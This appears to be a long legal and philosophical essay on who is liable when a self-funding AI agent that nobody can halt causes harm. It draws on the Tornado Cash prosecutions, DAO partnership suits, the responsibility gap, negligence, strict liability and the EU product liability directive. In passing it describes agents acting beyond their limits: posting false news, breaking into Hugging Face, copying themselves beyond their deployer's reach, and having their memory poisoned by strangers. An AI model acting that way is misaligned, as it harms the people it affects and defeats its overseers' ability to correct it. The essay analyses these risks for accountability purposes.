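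The comparison with a car maker leaves out much of the case against Pertsev. A car maker does not usually know which customers are bank robbers, or keep improving the features that help them escape. But the objection about time is serious. The court said that the founders were responsible for the software because they had chosen to make it unstoppable, and that reasoning puts no time limit on their responsibility.

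The argument also depends on how much of the mixer's use was criminal, and estimates differ widely. The Dutch court's broadest count of stolen ether came to $2.2 billion, almost 30% of everything deposited. The $1.2 billion in the charge is about 16%. Foundation gives a US Treasury measure of about 7%. At Storm's trial in New York, an FBI expert attributed about half of the volume between 2020 and 2022 to 16 major hacks and scams. It is much easier to convict a developer of accepting the risk if they know that half of a tool's use is criminal than if they think the share is 7%.

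Pertsev has appealed. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz) is one attendee's account of a preliminary hearing at which the lawyers argued about the website, the part of the mixer that the developers could still change. Prosecutors had said that most transactions went through the website, based on 123 records from a single relayer over one week. The defence called that sample too small. If most thieves avoided the website, changing it would have stopped few of them. Coin Center (2025), an American cryptocurrency policy group that gave an expert opinion for the defence, also disputes that Tornado Cash is a "service".

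Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his case. By mid-2026 the appeal court had not set a date, and the moderator of the event where de Boer spoke hoped for a hearing in 2027.

The Dutch conviction and *Van Loon* do not contradict each other, although immutability counted against a developer in the first and protected the code in the second. Willett asked whether anybody owned the pools, while the Dutch judges asked who was responsible for creating and running the mixer. A program's developers can still be answerable for releasing it even if nobody owns it today.

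### The prosecution of Roman Storm

American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in 2023. According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), they continued to prosecute Storm after *Van Loon* on three counts of conspiracy: to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and to violate sanctions. Judge Katherine Polk Failla presided over his trial in New York in July and August 2025.

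Prosecution witnesses said that Storm could have changed the code to keep criminals out and chose not to, according to *Cryptocurrency Victory Amid a Shifting Political Environment*, an account of the trial by the law firm Venable. The defence answered that he could not control the software once it was live. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) adds that prosecutors put the founders' profits at more than $12 million, while the defence denied that Storm had profited from other people's use of the mixer or had any agreement with the criminals who used it. Prosecutors tried to show what Storm knew with promotional T-shirts that had washing machines on them and a message he sent after the Axie Infinity theft, telling colleagues that they were finished.

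The jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting count and could not agree on the other two. Venable suggests that the count was easier to prove because it required only that Storm had knowingly failed to get a licence. That does not fit well with the firm's own account of the charge, which prosecutors had narrowed before the trial to moving money that Storm knew came from crime. IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025) describes the conviction in the same terms. The jurors must therefore have accepted that he knew about criminal money. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell what they made of his claim that he could not stop it.

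Storm has asked Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. His lawyers argue that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes the April 2026 hearing, where the defence said that maintaining a lawful business for ordinary users did not make him an accomplice of the criminals among them. Prosecutors replied that his work had helped the launderers and earned him money from them. His lawyers have since cited a Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music.

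Failla had not ruled by late August 2026, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). She set a retrial on the two undecided counts for 26 April 2027. Storm faces up to 40 years in prison on those counts and up to five on his existing conviction. An acquittal based on his lack of control would give American deployers of agents that no one can shut down a defence that the Dutch court rejected in Pertsev's case. They would get much less guidance from an acquittal on narrower grounds, such as a lack of evidence that he made any agreement with criminals.

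### Groups that run software by vote

Storm and Pertsev were easy to identify. When thousands of token holders share control of some software, a victim may not know who they are, and there may be no company to sue. American courts have dealt with this by applying an old partnership rule. In California, as in most states, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to and never registered anything. Each partner is personally liable for all the partnership's debts.

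The main test involved bZx, a trading platform that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company behind it, bZeroX, held administrator keys that could change the software and pause trading. In August 2021 the company passed control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO. One founder had told supporters that the team would be unable to comply when regulators asked it to, because it would have given everything to the community.

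In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO for running an illegal trading business. The DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC served the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several industry groups objected that this was not proper service and that a DAO could not be sued.

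Judge William Orrick rejected both objections in December 2022 in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. He held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together for a common purpose. Members had discussed the lawsuit online, which showed that the notice had reached them. He still told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder if it could, and it served the two founders. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned the DAO from trading, and ordered it and the companies hosting its website to take the site down.

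A default judgment is weak evidence about the merits, because nobody argued the other side. The order could also do more than a similar order against Tornado Cash's pools, because the DAO had inherited the power to change its software and an identifiable business hosted its website. The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that this punished people for taking part in governance and would discourage others.

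Private victims have used partnership law against the same DAO. In November 2021 a hacker used a malicious email attachment to get private keys from a bZx developer's computer and stole about $55 million. Users who had together lost about $1.7 million sued in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns allowed claims against several alleged token holders to continue. He thought it plausible that the holders were partners, because they could propose and vote on changes and share out the money in the DAO's treasury. If the victims proved this at trial, a partner with a thousandth of the tokens could owe the full $1.7 million.

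Judge Vince Chhabria took the idea further in November 2024, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Lido is a service that pools customers' ether and earns rewards on it by helping to run Ethereum. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms that held them. Chhabria found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership and that three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were partners, because they had allegedly taken an active part in running it. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege enough involvement. He and Burns both assumed that the alleged facts were true and decided only that the claims could proceed, without finding anybody liable.

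A case about Uniswap came out differently. Uniswap is a set of smart contracts through which people swap one token for another, and anyone can use it to offer a new token for sale. Buyers who had lost money on fraudulent tokens could not identify the issuers, so they sued the company that had developed Uniswap, its founder and its investors. In August 2023 Failla, who later presided over Storm's trial, dismissed the case, *Risley v. Universal Navigation*. She compared the suit to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody had used the car to rob a bank. An appeal court upheld her decision on the federal securities claims in February 2025 but sent the state-law claims back to her. She dismissed those too in March 2026, ruling that providing a platform where fraud can occur is different from helping to commit it.

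The court left the Uniswap buyers with nobody they could hold accountable. Uniswap's contracts had worked properly and served many honest traders, while strangers had created the fraudulent tokens. Failla's comparison would help the Leeds engineer less, because the agent posted the false news itself and the engineer cannot tell the buyers to sue a person who misused it. The lack of a human fraudster also makes prosecution harder. Pertsev and Storm faced charges of dealing with the proceeds of other people's crimes, but a program cannot commit a crime that its deployer could be accused of assisting.

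### What the rulings mean for the four cases

The proceedings turned on different facts, partly because they applied different laws.

| Proceeding | Who could change the software | What else mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Loon* | Nobody, for the pools | Nobody could own the pools or exclude users | Treasury could not block the pools |
| Pertsev | Nobody, for the pools; the team, for other parts | Knowledge, continued work, income from tokens | Conviction, under appeal |
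| Storm | The two sides disagreed | Knowledge and alleged profits | Conviction on one count; two undecided |
| Ooki DAO | The DAO | A working website; no defence | Default judgment |
| bZx DAO | The DAO; a developer held some keys | Votes and a shared treasury | Claim could proceed |
| Lido DAO | The DAO, for much of the system | Active part in governance | Claim could proceed against three of four firms |
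| Uniswap | Nobody, for the core contracts | Strangers issued the fraudulent tokens | Claims dismissed |

People with power over the software were easier to hold responsible, but Pertsev's conviction shows that a lack of power is not always a defence. Knowledge mattered most in the criminal cases. Profit was evidence of motive and, in the partnership cases, a sign that token holders were running a business together. A website that somebody maintained gave the CFTC somewhere to deliver papers and something that a hosting company could remove. Dutch prosecutors could point to Tornado Cash's website as a part of the system that its developers could still have changed.

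**In Case A, the deployer is known and has a stop key.** Suppose the Leeds engineer had kept a stop key, read complaints about the false news, and left the agent running because it was paying the engineer a share of its profits. The engineer would have had control, knowledge and a financial interest, and could not argue, as Pertsev did, that they were helpless. A court could also order the engineer to stop the agent and expect the order to work. An engineer who used the key as soon as the first complaint arrived would be in a much stronger position, because the buyers would have to show that releasing the agent was itself wrong.

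**Case B: a known deployer without a stop key.** On the Dutch court's reasoning, the missing off switch is no excuse, because the engineer is responsible for its absence. But Pertsev knew about the thefts and kept working, whereas nothing suggests that the Leeds engineer expected the agent to spread false news. The engineer also received no income from it. A prosecutor would have a far stronger case if the agent had posted false news during testing and the engineer had released it anyway.

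These rulings give deployers mixed incentives. If courts punish people mainly for staying involved, a cautious deployer will release an agent, take no income from it and never look at it again, which leaves nobody watching for harm. Punishing people for leaving out controls would instead give deployers a reason to build a stop key. The Dutch court relied on both continued involvement and missing controls, and the appeal may show which matters more.

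The partnership cases could also bring more people into case B. Holders of a Spore.fun agent's token have votes, so a victim might argue that they run the agents together. The argument would be weaker than the one against bZx's token holders, who could vote to share out a treasury. Someone who only hopes to sell a Spore.fun token at a higher price is not obviously a partner in a business.

**Case C: an unknown deployer whose agent uses intermediaries.** If the agent has a website with a contact form, a court following the Ooki case might accept legal papers delivered through it, enter judgment when nobody replies, and order the hosting company to remove the site. That could hinder the agent, but victims would get paid only if somebody could reach the agent's money. Partnership law helps only if a group released the agent and the victims can identify one member.

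**Case D: an unknown deployer whose agent uses no intermediaries.** Unlike in the Ooki case, there is no hosting company for a court to order to act. If the agent trades only through immutable smart contracts, *Van Loon* prevents the US Treasury from blocking those contracts as property under the 1977 Act. Victims would have to wait for the deployer to make a mistake that revealed its identity. If the deployer turned out to be a group in partnership, the first member the victims found could be liable for the whole loss but would have no way to turn the agent off.

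## Fault: blaming someone for releasing what they cannot recall

The Dutch court that convicted Alexey Pertsev did not accept helplessness as an excuse, because he had helped to design software without controls. The Leeds engineer has a further excuse, because nobody told the trading agent to post false news, whereas Tornado Cash did what its developers wrote it to do. People usually deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen and prevented, and by the time the agent posted the news, the engineer could neither foresee nor prevent it.

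### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were debating this excuse long before anyone built a self-funding agent. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly take the blame:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and was free to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so its maker and operator cannot predict or control what it does in a given situation.
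3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does in that situation.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from traffic patterns. It leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will improve on average, but could not have predicted that wait. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do their work.

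Most current agents learn somewhat differently. Hu and colleagues point out that the underlying model stays fixed while the agent stores its experience in a separate memory. The second premise still holds, because what an agent does depends on what it reads. One of their interviewees described how strangers flooded a Spore.fun agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

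Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap out of four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The engineer could not have predicted the false news |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The engineer cannot tell the buyers why the agent picked that token |
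| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to citizens | A regulator cannot say why its AI system rejected the buyers' complaint |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in advance | The engineer thought about profits and never asked who might lose |

Matthias's argument concerns culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the culpability gap is older than AI, because large organisations can spread a decision over so many people that no individual deserves blame for it. The gap in active responsibility is especially relevant to an agent that nobody can halt, because this gap arises before release, when the deployer can still address it.

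Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that the culpability gap arises in the situations people worry about. For Königs, a responsibility gap exists only if a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it did. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she cannot then control or predict. She makes no effort to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, because the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her carelessness, just as it would not excuse malice. Königs therefore challenges believers in the gap to say what conduct autonomy does excuse.

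He does not rule out that a gap may remain when everyone took proper care. The engineer in his example is an easy case because she took none. An engineer who tested an agent for months and then released it without a stop key is harder to judge. Whether she is at fault depends on whether a careful person would have released it in that form.

### Tracing blame back to the release

A drunk driver who can no longer steer is still to blame for a crash, because they chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. When someone lacks control at the moment of harm, the blame goes back to an earlier moment when they had control. Matthias takes his idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility includes tracing.

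With an agent no one can halt, the earlier moment is usually the release. Until then, the Leeds engineer could have tested the agent further, restricted what it could do, kept a stop key or dropped the project. An article in Solicitors Journal describes a Singapore case with similar reasoning, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault in a trading platform's systems led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the contracts were void for mistake, most of the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. But that program always produced the same output from the same input, so its programmer could work out in advance what it would do, which the deployer of an AI agent usually can't.

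Tracing blame back to an earlier decision works only if the person could see the danger at the time. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. People who deploy agents that no one can shut down usually have a safer choice, the same agent with a stop key. Matthias's argument may excuse them for failing to predict what the agent did, but it is a much weaker excuse for giving up the means of correcting it.

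The link between an agent's actions and its release weakens as the agent changes. Hu and colleagues ask who would be responsible for the descendants of a Spore.fun agent. A deployer might foresee that a trading agent could lie about a token, but not what its descendants would do ten years later with strategies that no person wrote. One can still blame the deployer for taking an open-ended risk with other people's property. But two deployers who release identical agents take the same risk, so on this view they are equally to blame even if only one of the agents hurts anybody.

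### Why people give up control

How much blame a deployer deserves also depends on why they gave up control. Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying decentralized agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Five were developers, and the others included founders, a manager and two researchers. The team also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from an Ethereum summit in 2025.

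The main motive was trust. One developer said that AIs would not trick people as humans do. Another said that investors felt safer when the agent held the private keys, because no person could suddenly sell the agent's tokens and crash the price. A third asked how anyone could deposit money with an agent without proof that nobody had tampered with it, and saw sealed hardware as the only solution. Interviewees also distrusted companies that concentrate power in a few hands.

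Hu and colleagues report no motive of escaping liability. This is weak evidence that nobody has that motive, since few people would admit it to a researcher. The sample was also small, and the team recruited many participants through other participants, which they acknowledge may have favoured people with similar views.

One developer said that someone else had launched an agent's coin, "but we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". If builders think that responsibility comes from control, they may expect to escape responsibility by giving up control. Courts would encourage them to do so by accepting a builder's inability to stop an agent as a defence.

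Hu and colleagues also found that people had not fully anticipated many of the problems their agents caused. This helps early deployers argue that they did not see the danger, but it helps later ones less, because they can read about poisoned memories and agents that publish material nobody can delete.

### How negligence law would treat a release

In a negligence claim, the court compares the defendant's conduct with a reasonable person's, so it can find the deployer at fault for releasing the agent even if the deployer could do nothing afterwards. Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care could mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot really predict. The answer depends largely on what harm the agent did.

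The Leeds buyers might lose at the first step, showing that the engineer owed them a duty of care. English courts are reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. The main exception, from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), covers defendants who took on responsibility towards the claimant, as a bank may when it vouches for a customer's finances. The engineer made no promises to the buyers and did not know they existed. A claim would have a much better chance if the agent had caused physical harm, for example by sabotaging a factory to profit from a fall in its share price and starting a fire that injured a worker.

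The worker would then have to show that the harm was foreseeable, though not the exact events that led to it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in an explosion. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps, so the boy won. The engineer might argue that a trading agent could foreseeably cheat investors but not burn down a factory. That argument would be weaker if the agent had tools for breaking into other computers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who warns that the usual legal assumptions about foresight may not fit systems whose behaviour emerges unpredictably.

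The court would also weigh the precautions that the engineer left out. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the comparison as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. English courts consider similar factors without using the formula.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of starting to cause harm. It would do £300,000 of damage before anyone noticed, and another £1.2 million over the following months if nobody could stop it. A stop key can prevent only the later damage, so it is worth 5% of £1.2 million, or £60,000 a year. If storing the key safely costs £2,000 a year, a reasonable deployer keeps it.

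Whoever holds the key might also steal from the agent's users. If users have deposited £1 million and there is a 1% chance each year that the holder steals all of it, the expected loss is £10,000 a year, and the key is still worth keeping. With £20 million in deposits, the expected loss rises to £200,000 a year and the key does more harm than good. A safer design could make the key worth keeping again, such as one that requires several signatures or one that can pause the agent but not move its money.

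On these figures, the first £300,000 of damage would have happened even if the deployer had kept a stop key, because nobody yet knew there was anything to stop. The earliest victims must therefore show that it was careless to release the agent at all, or to release it without more testing.

Finally, the engineer might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the release and the harm. A deliberate act by another person can break it, but does not always, and an agent is not a legal person. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders damaged a yacht after slipping away while their supervisors slept. Britain's highest court held that the supervisors could owe the owner a duty, since anyone would expect such damage if they left the offenders unwatched. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports a similar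 view from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The engineer would have a better argument if an outsider had manipulated the agent, unless a careful engineer would have guarded against that attack.

### Three deployers

Suppose a deployer destroys the stop key after telling a friend that nobody can blame her for an agent she cannot control. It is easy to trace blame back to that choice, because she could have kept control and gave it up to avoid answering for the harm she expected. In a negligence claim, her remark would show that she saw the danger, and she could not point to any benefit that justified the risk. The remark might also help to prove recklessness in a criminal trial. One of the founders behind Ooki DAO left similar evidence by telling supporters that the team would be unable to comply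 with regulators.

A second deployer destroys his key so that users need not trust him with their deposits. This is a real benefit, so he deserves less blame. But he gave up control just as deliberately, and a court would ask whether he could have protected users in some other way. He would find it hard to deny that he could, since one of Hu and colleagues' interviewees described a system in which one key, several signatories or a DAO could control an agent's updates, all with sealed hardware. His choice also endangered people it did not protect. Users who deposited money accepted the risk in return for a safer wallet, but the injured factory worker got nothing from the arrangement.

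The third deployer never meant to lose control. She kept a stop key and a backup, but a fire destroyed one and a flood the other, so any fault must lie in how she stored them. If the agent had instead copied itself to machines she did not know about, any fault would lie in how she contained it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of an agent that pays its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. Whether that owner was careless may depend on whether they made arrangements for this.

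If the third deployer took every reasonable precaution, negligence law leaves the victims with their losses, and only a rule that imposes liability without fault would make her pay. She may still owe them an explanation. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck owes the family an explanation, and perhaps an apology, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. It would be callous for him to call the death bad luck and walk away. This duty to answer does not depend on fault, and it does not by itself require him to pay.

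An accidental deployer can also become blameworthy after the release. In the English criminal case *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he did nothing about a fire he had started by accident. A deployer who learns that her agent is loose may be unable to stop it, but she can warn exchanges and the companies that host it, and keeping quiet to protect her reputation would be a new wrong.

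### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that blame may fall on whichever human is nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

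Unlike those pilots, the Leeds engineer had full control before the release. A hobbyist who launches an agent with a ready-made toolkit is closer to the pilots. Hu and colleagues list the lack of a kill switch as the default for decentralized agents, and a hobbyist may not know there was a choice. The toolkit's developers had more expertise and could have changed the default for thousands of users at once. Blaming only the hobbyist would give the developers little reason to change it.

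Some interviewees suggested appointing human "counselors" with the power to veto an agent's riskier actions. These counselors could easily end up in a "moral crumple zone", held responsible for actions they had little control over. This could happen if an agent makes thousands of trades an hour and the counselor has seconds to review each warning.

Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people, including engineers, testers and users, answerable for the same harm. This is a useful reminder when a court has only one defendant in front of it. But it does not establish how much each person should pay, and victims may still sue whoever is easiest to find.

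### Whom fault can reach

Known deployers can be held liable for fault in cases A and B. In case B, the deployer has no stop key, so the threat of liability can only influence what they do before the release. It might persuade a builder who wants users' trust to share a key among several people instead of destroying it. It will do less to deter someone who has little money to lose.

Fault is of little use in cases C and D, where nobody can identify the deployer. It may even make those cases more common, because a deployer who expects to be blamed for releasing an agent that no one can stop has a reason to release it anonymously. Privacy already matters to these builders. Hu and colleagues had trouble recruiting them for interviews, partly because many of them do not publish their contact details.

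A deployer may be identified too late for a negligence claim. Under English law, such a claim for anything other than personal injury generally expires fifteen years after the careless act, even if the damage has not happened by then. If someone carelessly releases an agent in 2026 and it destroys a business in 2042, the owners may know who released it and still have no claim in negligence.

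## Strict liability for whoever releases the agent

Strict liability would make a deployer answer for the harm her agent causes even if she took every reasonable precaution and still lost her stop key, a case in which she would not be liable for negligence. Victims would still have to prove that the agent caused their losses, but not that a reasonable person would have acted differently.

### Why drop the requirement of fault

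Strict liability would make trials simpler. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, points out that judges and juries in a negligence case may have to decipher current AI research before they can decide what counts as reasonable care.

The economist Steven Shavell described a less obvious advantage of strict liability in 1980. The harm an activity does depends on how carefully people do it and how much of it they do. Courts in negligence cases examine how careful the defendant was, but rarely ask whether the defendant should have done less of the activity, or none. Someone who takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they have no financial reason to cut back.

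Suppose a careful deployer expects her agent to earn £10,000 a year. She has taken every precaution worth its cost, but there is still a 5% chance each year that the agent does £300,000 of damage before anyone notices, so the expected harm is £15,000 a year. Negligence law would not make her pay for that damage, because she took reasonable care, so she releases the agent and keeps the £10,000. If she were strictly liable, she would expect to lose £5,000 a year and would not release it.

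A rule that affects the decision to release an agent is especially useful when no one can halt the agent afterward. A driver who has to pay for every accident can drive less the next year, but the deployer of such an agent cannot reduce its activity once it is released.

Solicitors Journal reports two worries about strict liability: it could deter people from using AI agents, and it treats careful and careless people alike. The second worry is only partly right, because careful deployers also pay after an accident but have fewer accidents. Deterrence is more serious when an agent benefits people who pay nothing for it. If the agent above also saved strangers £20,000 a year, its benefits would exceed its expected harm, but strict liability would still deter the deployer from releasing it.

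### Dynamite, reservoirs and tigers

American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everybody takes reasonable care. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI qualifies because the safeguards on a model are bound to be imperfect. He cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until nearly a week later.

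Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity must also be uncommon to count as abnormally dangerous. Agents that nobody can halt would easily meet that condition, though AI in general probably would not. A deployer might have a better defence in *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990), where a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway car. Ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so the court thought negligence law was enough. The deployer could likewise argue that the danger came from leaving out a stop key and that the victims should sue for negligence in that omission, though this comes close to admitting negligence.

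English law has an older rule about dangerous things that escape. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. The rule applies to people who put their land to an unusual use by bringing onto it something likely to do harm if it escapes. Solicitors Journal reports that a Singapore government agency discussed the case in May 2026 as a possible model for AI agents. The rule would need a lot of adapting, because Britain's highest court confirmed in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) that it protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury. It also requires an escape from the defendant's land, which does not describe an agent running on rented machines in several countries.

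Animals are a closer comparison. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) explains strict liability with the example of a tiger, whose owner in many places must pay for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a keeper who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. A law on AI agents could borrow that rule almost unchanged, so that a deployer could not escape liability by destroying a stop key.

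The difficulty is deciding which agents to treat like dangerous animals. Under the Act, a court can treat a whole species as dangerous, but two copies of the same agent may differ completely in what they can do, depending on their tools and money. Solicitors Journal suggests comparing a predictable, low-risk AI tool to a domestic animal and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions to a wild one. The keeper of a domestic animal is typically liable only if at fault or aware that the animal is dangerous. A self-funding agent could start in the first group and move into the second by buying more capabilities. The comparison is also weaker for an agent that no one can shut down, since a tiger can be shot.

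A more basic problem for the Leeds buyers is that they lost only money. Porcaro accepts that American courts have traditionally applied the dynamite rule to injuries and property damage, and *Rylands* does not cover purely financial losses either. He thinks courts might stretch the American rule, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could extend it. Until one of them does, the worker burned in the factory fire has a better claim than the buyers, just as in negligence.

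### The EU's new law on defective products

The most detailed strict liability law that could apply to AI agents is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original wording said (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Each member state has to pass its own version. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's guide updated in August 2026, lists three countries that had done so (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight more that had published bills.

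The Directive does not bind English courts, so in this example the engineer lives in Lyon and releases the agent in 2027. Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the user's own device or in the cloud. Source code on its own counts as information, so publishing it does not by itself create liability. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, including for their own use. An engineer who builds an agent from a downloaded model and a free toolkit is therefore its manufacturer.

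The engineer is liable only if the agent reached the market, or first went into use, "in the course of a commercial activity". The Directive does not define that phrase. An agent that sells its services to the public would almost certainly meet this condition, even if some of the services were free. An engineer who uses an agent to trade with personal savings could argue that the activity is private.

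People can claim only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, and nobody can claim for property used only for work or for data used for work. If the Lyon agent started the factory fire, the burned worker could claim, but the factory's owner could not claim for the building.

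Purely financial loss does not count, so people who bought a token because of the agent's false news would get nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. The Directive would not make the agent's manufacturer reimburse them. Excluding financial loss can produce odd results, because an agent that tricked somebody into sending it cryptocurrency would cause only a financial loss. If it instead deleted the only file containing that person's private key, it would destroy data, and the victim could arguably claim the value of the coins that nobody could then spend.

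Victims must also show that the product was defective, which means that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The liability is therefore not automatic, but several rules make a defect easier to prove:

- A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
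- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect was likely.
- A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer of a vulnerable product owes.

The second rule matters most for agents in sealed hardware. The engineer cannot hand over records that nobody can extract, so the victims cannot rely on a refusal to disclose. They can still argue that the sealed hardware makes proof excessively difficult.

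By default, manufacturers are not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Freeman and colleagues report that nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, have chosen to keep this defence, while Finland's bill leaves it out. Manufacturers will find the defence hard to use for agents that drift into fraud, because researchers have already described how that could happen.

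### The test of control

Manufacturers can also avoid paying by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence for software defects that arise while the product remains within the "manufacturer's control". Manufacturers have control if they can supply updates themselves or through somebody else, or if they allow others to add components or make changes.

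The definition does not mention switching a product off, so a deployer whose stop key can only pause an agent may lack control in the Directive's sense. A deployer who can replace the agent's code has control, and is liable for dangerous behaviour the agent learns later. If she destroys the key that lets her replace the code, she can use the defence for any defect that arises afterwards. The Dutch court that convicted Pertsev treated giving up control as a reason to hold him responsible, but under this part of the Directive, giving up control may protect a deployer from liability.

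A recital to the Directive, which guides judges without binding them, supports the opposite view. It says that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that this behaviour causes. Victims could therefore argue that the agent was defective from its first day, because it could learn to do harm and nobody could correct it. This is the more convincing reading for an agent released without a stop key. It would help victims less if the deployer destroyed the key a year later.

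Claims under the Directive normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Another recital treats an AI system as a new product from the date its continuous learning changes its purpose and makes it more dangerous, which would restart the time limit. A person who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as the new manufacturer. The Directive names no one as the new manufacturer when the agent makes the change itself.

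### When the manufacturer is abroad or unknown

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, they can claim from a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or dispatches goods for others. When they cannot identify any of these, they can ask a distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads consumers to believe it is the seller.

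These rules would help somebody hurt by a household agent that an anonymous developer sold through a shop in Berlin. They help much less when a deployer sets an agent running, because nobody has imported or sold it. A company that rents a computer to the agent is neither a distributor of the agent nor a fulfilment service provider, since the definition of the latter covers warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.

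The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into its own product, the business is liable for the software's defects and the volunteers who wrote it are not. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does requiring personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away an AI model to attract customers for its paid services, because the company may be supplying the model in the course of business.

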